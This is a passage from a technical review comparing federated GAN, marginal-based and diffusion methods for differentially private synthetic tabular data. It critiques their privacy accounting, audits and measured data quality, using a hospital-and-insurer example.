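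The improvement is clearest on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where one party held the top half of each image and the other held the bottom half. Yuan and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of real and synthetic data. VertiGAN's distance was 3.2 times VFLGAN's, which was about twice that of a centrally trained GAN. About half of VertiGAN's digits were unrecognisable or had halves that did not join up.

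The next table gives the F1 scores of classifiers trained on synthetic rows and tested on real ones. Its columns with noise are for a stated ε of 10, the only privacy budget for which the paper reports quality.

| Table | Real data | VertiGAN, no noise | VFLGAN, no noise | VertiGAN, noise | VFLGAN, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Red wines | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
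| White wines | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

VFLGAN did at least as well as VertiGAN in every comparison. But adding noise apparently raised VFLGAN's score on the income table from 0.54 to 0.71, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. If randomness can account for a difference of 0.17, it could also account for VFLGAN's lead of 0.11 on the same table without noise.

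### Why the stated ε does not hold

VFLGAN adds noise only to the first layer of each party's discriminator. It clips that layer's gradient to length $C$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2\sigma C$, because replacing one record can change the clipped gradient by up to $2C$. Yuan and colleagues argue that real data enter the network only through this layer, so everything after it counts as post-processing.

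The argument fails because the later layers also train on real patients' data, with no noise added to their gradients. If the first layer kept its random starting values throughout training, it would reveal nothing about anyone, and by the paper's reasoning the whole GAN would have ε = 0. But the later layers could still learn to recognise individual patients from the first layer's output and pass what they learned on to the generators.

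Choosing which generator to release also leaks a little information about the real data. Yuan and colleagues pick the point in training at which the synthetic data are closest to the real data, but they leave this choice out of their privacy accounting. The small loss of quality at ε = 10 is therefore not evidence that actual protection would reduce quality so little.

### The VFLGAN audit

Yuan and colleagues also estimated how much the synthetic tables leak in practice. They tested whether a classifier can distinguish synthetic tables made with one chosen record from tables made without it, as Ganev and colleagues did in their test of preprocessing.

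They picked two targets in each dataset that they expected to be especially exposed. The first was the record furthest from its nearest neighbour. The second was the record with the largest number of outlying values. A value is outlying if it lies outside the middle half of its column by more than the width of that half. For example, if the middle half of patients have white-cell counts between 5 and 9, any count above 13 or below 1 is outlying.

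For each target, they trained 100 generators with it and 100 without it. They summarised each synthetic table using either simple column statistics or the correlations between columns. They trained the classifier on 140 of the tables, tested it on the other 60, and averaged the results over five such splits.

Each cell below gives the average AUC with column statistics, then with correlations.

| Target | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
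|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, most isolated | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| Incomes, most outlying values | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
| Red wines, most isolated | 0.59 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.50 |
| Red wines, most outlying values | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.51 |
| White wines, most isolated | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.51 |
| White wines, most outlying values | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.51 |

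The paper calls these values accuracy in one place and AUC in another, but guessing gives 0.5 for both. They average 0.56 without noise and 0.49 at either noise setting. Only the 0.65 is clearly better than guessing. With 200 tables per target, a classifier that guessed would typically miss 0.5 by 0.04 or more, so chance could explain many of the other values.

The audit can detect leakage when there is a lot of it. With only 100 or 200 training records, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.98, while LOGAN, DOMIAS and other earlier attacks reached at most 0.63. The comparison favours the audit because it targets one vulnerable record and assumes the attacker knows all the others, whereas the earlier attacks had to judge every record.

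A low score is much harder to interpret. An audit AUC below about 0.6 doesn't establish that existing attacks will fail, although Yuan and colleagues infer that it does. The audit reduces each table to summary statistics, which may hide the rows around the target that an attack such as Gen-LRA uses. It also covers only two records per dataset, and other people may be more exposed.

The audit also could not have exposed the error in the privacy proof. Each test used 30 tables with the target and 30 without. Even if the classifier had got all 60 right, the result would have shown only that the true positive rate was probably above 90% and the false positive rate below 10%. Those rates imply an ε of at least about 2.2, which is consistent with both stated values.

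A second audit applied the same test to the intermediate features that the server receives, and the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.58, with or without noise. This offers some reassurance about an independent server, but the hospital and the insurer already know who is in the table. The audit did not test whether anyone could work out B's blood counts from B's features. Yuan and colleagues left attacks by insiders to future work. *VFLGAN-TS* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a successor for time series, includes an enhanced audit of both the training framework and the synthetic data.

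### VT-GAN and its conditional vectors

VT-GAN, also called GTV, divides one GAN between the server and the parties. The server holds the first layers of the generator and the last layers of the discriminator, and each party holds the remaining layers for its own columns. Keeping the generator's last layers with the parties protects their data. If the server produced the synthetic rows, it could compare them with the features the parties return, learn how the parties' layers work, and use this to reconstruct real records.

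Like CTGAN, VT-GAN samples rare categories more often. At each step, one party picks a category from one of its columns and sends the server a code for it, called a conditional vector, along with the row numbers of matching rows. If the hospital sends one code for rows 1, 2 and 3 and another for rows 4, 5 and 6, the server learns which of these rows share a category. After enough steps, it could rebuild every categorical column. It could then work out what the codes mean by comparing their frequencies with the category frequencies in the published table.

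To prevent this, the parties shuffle their rows into the same random order after every round and keep that order secret from the server, so row 3 describes a different person in the next round. The party that picked the category also hides the row numbers from the other parties. Otherwise the insurer might notice that the same 100 customers kept coming up together and infer that they share something rare, such as an experimental treatment. The other parties therefore send features for all their rows, and the server selects the ones it needs.

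The server may still be able to track customers despite the shuffling. It receives features for all the insurer's rows whenever the hospital picks the category, and a customer's features probably change only slightly between nearby rounds. If those features are distinctive, the server could recognize the customer under a new row number. The paper does not test this.

In *GTV*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried nine ways of dividing the layers between the server and two parties. The best division gave an F1 score 2.7% below that of a centrally trained GAN, averaged over five tables. It kept the main blocks of both networks on the server, which leaves less processing between the patients' records and what the server receives. With five parties instead of two, the gap in F1 score between classifiers trained on real and synthetic data grew from 0.11 to 0.19. Quality also fell when one party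 held the outcome and the other held most of the columns that predict it, as could happen with a hospital and an insurer.

An earlier version, *GTV* (Zhao, van Moorsel and colleagues, 2023), discussed membership inference without testing it. The 2025 version tested the *GAN-Leaks* attack that uses only synthetic records. Even without noise, the attack had little success on any of the five tables, though it did slightly better on the smallest, which has 5,000 loan customers. These are average results from one of the weaker attacks, so they are weak evidence about the risk to patients like B.

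Zhao and colleagues also trained VT-GAN with DP-SGD on the whole discriminator, at ε = 1, 5 and 10. This made the attack less successful on two of the tables, but the gap in F1 score rose above 0.5, more than five times the gap without noise, so they advise against strong privacy settings. Noise on the whole discriminator was far more damaging than VFLGAN's first-layer noise at the same stated ε of 10, although the two papers used different GANs and mostly different data.

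DP-SGD does not protect the features sent to the server, because the parties compute them directly from real records. Two people with the same values in the hospital's columns could have the same features. If the insurer ran the server, it would know whose rows these were, and could infer one customer's diagnosis from another's. VT-GAN therefore needs an independent server that does not collude with any party. Gradients could also leak data. The VT-GAN papers argue that a known attack for recovering data from gradients would not work in their setting, but *FedEvolve* (Srinivasan and Wu) lists shared gradients among the significant privacy risks of existing column-split schemes.

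## Federated table synthesis without a GAN

In Zhu and colleagues' central tests, noise roughly halved the usefulness of CTGAN's tables, so hospitals that need a small ε have reason to consider other generators. The main alternative is marginal-based synthesis. A marginal is a table of counts for a few columns, such as the number of patients with each combination of age group and treatment. The hospitals add noise to some of these counts, fit a probability distribution to the noisy counts and draw synthetic rows from it. Marginal-based methods did best in NIST's 2018 and 2020 competitions for private synthetic data, according to *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), while a GAN entered in 2018 did poorly.

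### A table of counts with noise

Each patient falls into exactly one cell of a marginal, so adding or removing a patient changes one count by 1. If the hospitals add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every count, the Rényi formula gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma$ = 10 and δ = 0.0001, ε is 0.43. The noise might turn out as follows:

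| Age and treatment | True count | Noise | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, standard | 1,480 | +7 | 1,487 |
| Under 40, experimental | 20 | −12 | 8 |
| 40 or over, standard | 8,420 | −4 | 8,416 |
| 40 or over, experimental | 80 | +15 | 95 |

To make a synthetic row, the hospitals pick a cell with probability proportional to its noisy count. About 14.9% of the rows will be younger patients on the standard treatment, compared with 14.8% in the real data. The rare cells are much less accurate. In the real data, 1.3% of younger patients and 0.9% of older ones had the experimental treatment, but the noisy counts give 0.5% and 1.1%, so older patients wrongly appear more likely to have had it.

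The hospitals can add the outcome with a second marginal, which counts patients by treatment and outcome. They draw an age and a treatment from the first table, then draw an outcome from the second, given that treatment. This simple graphical model assumes that age affects the outcome only through the treatment. If that is badly wrong, the hospitals also have to count patients by age and outcome.

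### Where the privacy budget goes

A table with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs of columns. At ε = 1, the hospitals could count one pair with a noise standard deviation of 4.4, 30 pairs with 24, or all 1,225 with 154. Noise at that last level would obscure the counts in all the small cells, so it matters a great deal which marginals the hospitals choose.

AIM, one of the strongest methods, chooses them one at a time. It gives each candidate a score, which in simplified form is

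$$u = \lVert M - \hat{M} \rVert_1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\, n$$

where $M$ contains the real counts, $\hat{M}$ the counts in the current synthetic data and $n$ the number of cells. The last term is the total error that the noise is expected to add. Suppose the current synthetic data treat age and treatment as unrelated. They would then contain 1,485, 15, 8,415 and 85 patients in the four cells. Each count is off by 5, so the total error is 20, but noise with $\sigma$ = 10 would add about 32. The score is −12, and counting this table would probably do more harm than good. If the synthetic data got treatment and outcome wrong by 900 patients in total, that table would score 868. AIM then picks a table at random, strongly favouring high scores, because always taking the highest could reveal something about a patient.

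DP-SGD uses some of its privacy budget at every training step, because each step takes a new noisy measurement with one value per parameter. Training a GAN can take from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of steps. A noisy count, by contrast, uses privacy budget only once. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2025) points out that the generator can then fit the counts for any number of steps without using the real data again.

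### Central comparisons at equal ε

The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes a benchmark of 12 private generators on seven datasets in which the marginal-based methods beat every GAN. Relaxing the privacy setting did not help DP-CTGAN (CTGAN trained with DP-SGD), and it helped PATE-GAN only above an ε of about 3. More noise therefore cannot fully explain the GANs' poor results.

Chen and colleagues left ordinary GANs out of their benchmark because they had performed badly before, but included the diffusion model TabDDPM. At ε = 1, averaged over five datasets, TabDDPM had a fidelity error of 0.76, against 0.13 for AIM and 0.12 for PrivMRF, another marginal-based method. Real data had an error of 0.06. TabDDPM's training loss did not converge properly with DP-SGD. GEM, a neural network that trains on noisy marginals instead of noisy gradients, had an error of 0.33.

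AIM is accurate but can be slow. On a physics dataset, it took 18 minutes when every numerical column had 100 equal bins, but 690 minutes with a method that produced fewer bins, probably because AIM counted more marginals and built a more complicated model. GEM took six minutes or less.

### FLAIM: a trusted server adds the noise

Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2023), in *FLAIM*, adapted AIM to clients that take part only occasionally. In each round:

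1. The server picks some of the clients at random.
2. Each client uses AIM's score on its own records to choose one or more marginals.
3. The clients send their exact counts through secure aggregation.
4. The server adds noise to the sums and updates the shared model.

A client with unusual patients can choose a poor marginal in the second step. The third hospital's patients are young, so their ages would differ from the model's even if the model described all 10,000 patients perfectly. FLAIM therefore lowers the score of a marginal whose individual columns look unusual at that client. This correction uses some of the privacy budget because the server estimates the overall distribution of each column with noise.

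FLAIM is the only paper here that directly compares a federated GAN with a federated marginal-based method at the same stated ε. Maddock and colleagues simulated 100 clients with different data and measured how improbable real test records were under each model, so lower is better. All rows use ε = 5.

| Method | Incomes | Card payments | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated CTGAN | 37.1 | 83.8 | 62.7 |
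| Federated, single-column counts only | 25.3 | 18.0 | 44.9 |
| FLAIM without the correction | 29.4 | 18.0 | 45.4 |
| FLAIM | 20.9 | 16.2 | 41.6 |
| Central CTGAN | 28.6 | 27.6 | 45.9 |
| Central AIM | 19.2 | 15.6 | 40.9 |

The federated GAN did worse on all three tables than a model built only from single-column counts. It also took 500 rounds, while FLAIM took ten.

The test may exaggerate the gap. A GAN does not assign probabilities to records, so its score depends on an extra estimate made from its output. Maddock and colleagues also trained the federated GAN with DP-FedSGD, which is designed to protect all of a client's data, whereas FLAIM's ε covers one record. If they used DP-FedSGD in its original form, the GAN had to meet a much stricter privacy requirement. However, AIM also beat CTGAN in the central rows, which are not affected by the occasional participation or this possible mismatch.

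FLAIM's error on sets of three columns was 1.3 to 2.8 times that of central AIM across seven datasets, at ε = 1 and with a tenth of the clients taking part in each of ten rounds. The gap should be smaller for three hospitals that take part in every round.

The hospitals would have to trust the server, because it sees exact sums before it adds the noise. Secure aggregation does little to protect them if they choose different marginals. For example, if only the third hospital picks age and treatment, the sum is that hospital's own table.

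DistAIM, an alternative in the same paper, does not need a single trusted server. Clients split their counts into secret shares for three computing servers, which jointly choose the marginals and add the noise. This protects the counts as long as no two of the servers collude. Maddock and colleagues report that each client exchanged 80 MB with DistAIM on the income table, compared with 0.06 MB with FLAIM. DistAIM had less than half FLAIM's error when each method used its best number of rounds. That much traffic might be a problem for a phone but not for a hospital, so DistAIM looks like the better choice for the three hospitals.

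### FedDPSyn: encrypted counts and two servers

The hospitals could avoid all this by each making a private synthetic table and combining the three. *FedDPSyn* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with PrivBayes, a marginal-based method. In almost every case, the combined table had more than twice the error of one made from pooled data, even for single columns. Adding clients increased the error. Each client has fewer records, so the noise distorts its table more, and it may also use some of its privacy budget on a relationship that is strong locally but weak overall.

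FedDPSyn instead computes the joint counts under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows comparisons and absolute values as well as sums and products:

1. A key server creates the keys and keeps the secret one.
2. Each hospital encrypts its counts for every column and every pair of columns.
3. A computation server adds them up and scores how strongly each pair of columns is related, all on encrypted numbers.
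4. It chooses pairs at random according to these scores, still without decrypting anything.
5. The servers add noise to the chosen counts, and only then does the key server decrypt them.

The score in the third step compares the real counts with those expected if the columns were unrelated. For age and treatment, the score totals 20 patients, as in the AIM example. Rounding errors in the encrypted random choice can increase ε by up to 5%.

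Both servers must follow the protocol and not collude, since together they could decrypt each hospital's exact counts. Security against either server alone also depends on the encryption being hard to break.

Zhang and colleagues timed the scheme with four clients and a table of 32,561 people and 15 columns. In a simulation, the servers' work took just under 20 minutes after each client had encrypted its counts. Each client took about 19 hours to compute and encrypt roughly 13,000 counts, or around five seconds per count. At that rate, a table with 50 columns would take each hospital about nine days. CKKS is far faster but does not support exact comparisons. The experiments on the encrypted scheme measured time rather than data quality, and no full prototype had been built, so the claim that the scheme matches central synthesis in accuracy is untested.

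### HeteroFedSyn: the clients add the noise

*HeteroFedSyn* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest-but-curious server, so each client adds noise before sending anything. Each patient's record is at only one hospital, so the three hospitals' ε values are not added together. If every hospital uses ε = 1, the whole scheme also has ε = 1. *Tabular Data Synthesis with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) calls this parallel composition.

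An example from *HeteroFedSyn* shows why the clients cannot choose marginals separately. At one client, 40% of the people are adult men, 40% are teenage girls, and adult women and teenage boys make up 10% each. At a second client of the same size, the proportions are reversed. Sex and age are strongly related at both clients, but in the combined data all four groups are equally common, so sex and age are unrelated.

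Each client therefore sends noisy counts for all pairs of columns at the start, using a small part of its privacy budget. To reduce traffic and noise, it first compresses each pair's table of counts into a few numbers (ten in the main tests) with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. The server adds up the compressed tables and estimates how strongly each pair is related. It subtracts the expected effect of the noise, which would otherwise make unrelated columns look related. It then requests the most useful marginals, and the clients use most of their privacy budget to send them.

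In the adaptive version, the server updates its scores as it goes. If the age-treatment and treatment-outcome marginals already explain most of the link between age and outcome, the server can use the budget for other marginals.

The next table gives the average error on range queries, such as the share of people between two ages, with five clients and ε = 1. The central method is PrivSyn, which HeteroFedSyn builds on.

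| Data | Rows | Central | HeteroFedSyn, adaptive | Federated, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 32,562 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Online shoppers | 12,331 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.051 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Obesity | 2,112 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| Insurance | 1,339 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.053 |

Choosing marginals helped a lot on the two largest tables but not at all on the smallest, which has only seven columns. Differences between the clients' data hardly affected the results, but the error grew with the number of clients, since each client adds its own noise. The machine-learning results are too erratic to rank the methods by. On the shoppers' data, for example, central synthesis scored better at ε = 0.2 than at ε = 5.

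Li and colleagues give growth rates for running time rather than measurements. The server's work grows mainly with the fourth power of the number of columns, so going from 15 columns to 50 could multiply it by more than 120. The privacy accounting for the adaptive version needs correcting. With 15 columns and the standard settings, a single marginal would use 3.5 times the entire privacy budget under the printed rule, presumably because the rule multiplies where it should divide.

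*HeteroFedSyn* describes its framework as the first of its kind, although FLAIM appeared more than two years earlier. The paper does not compare the framework with FLAIM, and it includes no GAN.

### Federated diffusion with DP-SGD

*Federated Diffusion Modeling with Differential Privacy for Tabular Data Synthesis* (Sattarov, Schreyer and Borth, 2024) keeps DP-SGD but replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. Each client trains the model on its own rows, adding noise to the gradients, and the server averages the results. As in PP-FedGAN, this noise should protect patients even from the server.

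The tests used four tables of financial, census and marketing data, with five clients. Adding noise at ε = 1 improved a combined privacy score by 34% over training without noise, but made the synthetic data 15% less useful for training classifiers and reduced its statistical similarity to the real data by 14%. Training took 3.5 hours with 100 local steps per round and 28 hours with 1,000. When the clients' data differed, going beyond 100 steps also made the synthetic data worse, because the local models drifted apart.

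These losses seem small compared with TabDDPM's failure in the central benchmark at the same ε. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so it is unclear which result the hospitals should expect. Sattarov and colleagues did not test a GAN or a marginal-based method. The closest evidence is Zhu and colleagues' central test, in which neither CTGAN nor TabDDPM was consistently more useful after noise was added to both, though the amount of noise is uncertain.

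### When a neural network is the better choice

Graphical models become impractical when most columns are strongly related to one another. Chen, Gong and Wang give an example with 100 possible values per column. A group of three columns then has a million possible combinations, but if extra relationships force the model to use groups of five, there are ten billion, far too many to estimate. The hospitals could have this problem because several blood counts measure nearly the same thing.

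A neural network avoids storing a probability for every combination of values by producing sample rows instead. Chen, Gong and Wang's generator, MargNet, chooses marginals much as AIM does, adds noise to them, and trains a network until its synthetic rows match the noisy counts. On three tables with weak relationships between most columns, MargNet was about as good as AIM and much faster. On four tables with many strong relationships, it gave the best results in most settings. One of these four holds sensor readings in 39 columns and the other three are Gaussian test data, so little of this evidence comes from real tables.

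This is evidence for neural networks but not necessarily for GANs, because MargNet has no discriminator and does not use DP-SGD. MargNet might also be easy to federate, because only the counts come from real patients. Hospitals could supply these counts through DistAIM's secret shares or HeteroFedSyn's noisy uploads, though none of these papers tests that combination.

The case for a GAN is strongest when counts over a few columns capture little of the data's structure. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and whether it is a 3 depends on the arrangement of many pixels at once. The intensive-care records that Chen and colleagues attacked in *GAN-Leaks* have 1,071 yes-or-no entries per patient, which form more than 570,000 pairs. Marginal-based methods would have to ignore nearly all of these pairs. It is an open question whether a private GAN would do better on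 such records, but Bie and colleagues' GAN worked well on digits at ε = 10.

### Which schemes have faced attacks

Researchers have attacked marginal-based generators mainly in their central versions. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) presents a membership attack on each generator. In *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) extended this work to a third generator, Private-GSD, and won a competition for attacks on synthetic data. Their attack is more accurate than other leading attacks and orders of magnitude faster because it uses knowledge of which generator produced the table. This helps because a marginal-based generator reproduces the combinations it counted much more faithfully than the rest, so an attacker can focus on those.

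In *TAMIS* (2025), one attack on MST had average success rates from 50% (random guessing) to 70% across five settings. *TAMIS* also suggests that some of the leakage from PrivBayes comes from correlations that its differential privacy guarantee does not cover. A formal guarantee alone therefore does not make a marginal-based generator safe, especially if ε is large.

The published evaluations of FLAIM, DistAIM, FedDPSyn and HeteroFedSyn measure data quality or overhead, so only their formal guarantees support their privacy claims. Sattarov and colleagues attacked their diffusion model to test whether an attacker could single people out, link records or infer missing attributes, but they did not test whether an attacker could tell if a person was in the training data. The measured risk changed with the number of local training steps even though ε stayed at 1, so these scores cannot replace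 the formal guarantee.

The guarantees of the marginal-based schemes also assume that the possible values of every column are public. HeteroFedSyn divides the range of each numerical column into 100 bins. If the hospitals took that range from their own patients, they would recreate the leak that Ganev and colleagues found with PrivBayes and MST, which are also marginal-based.
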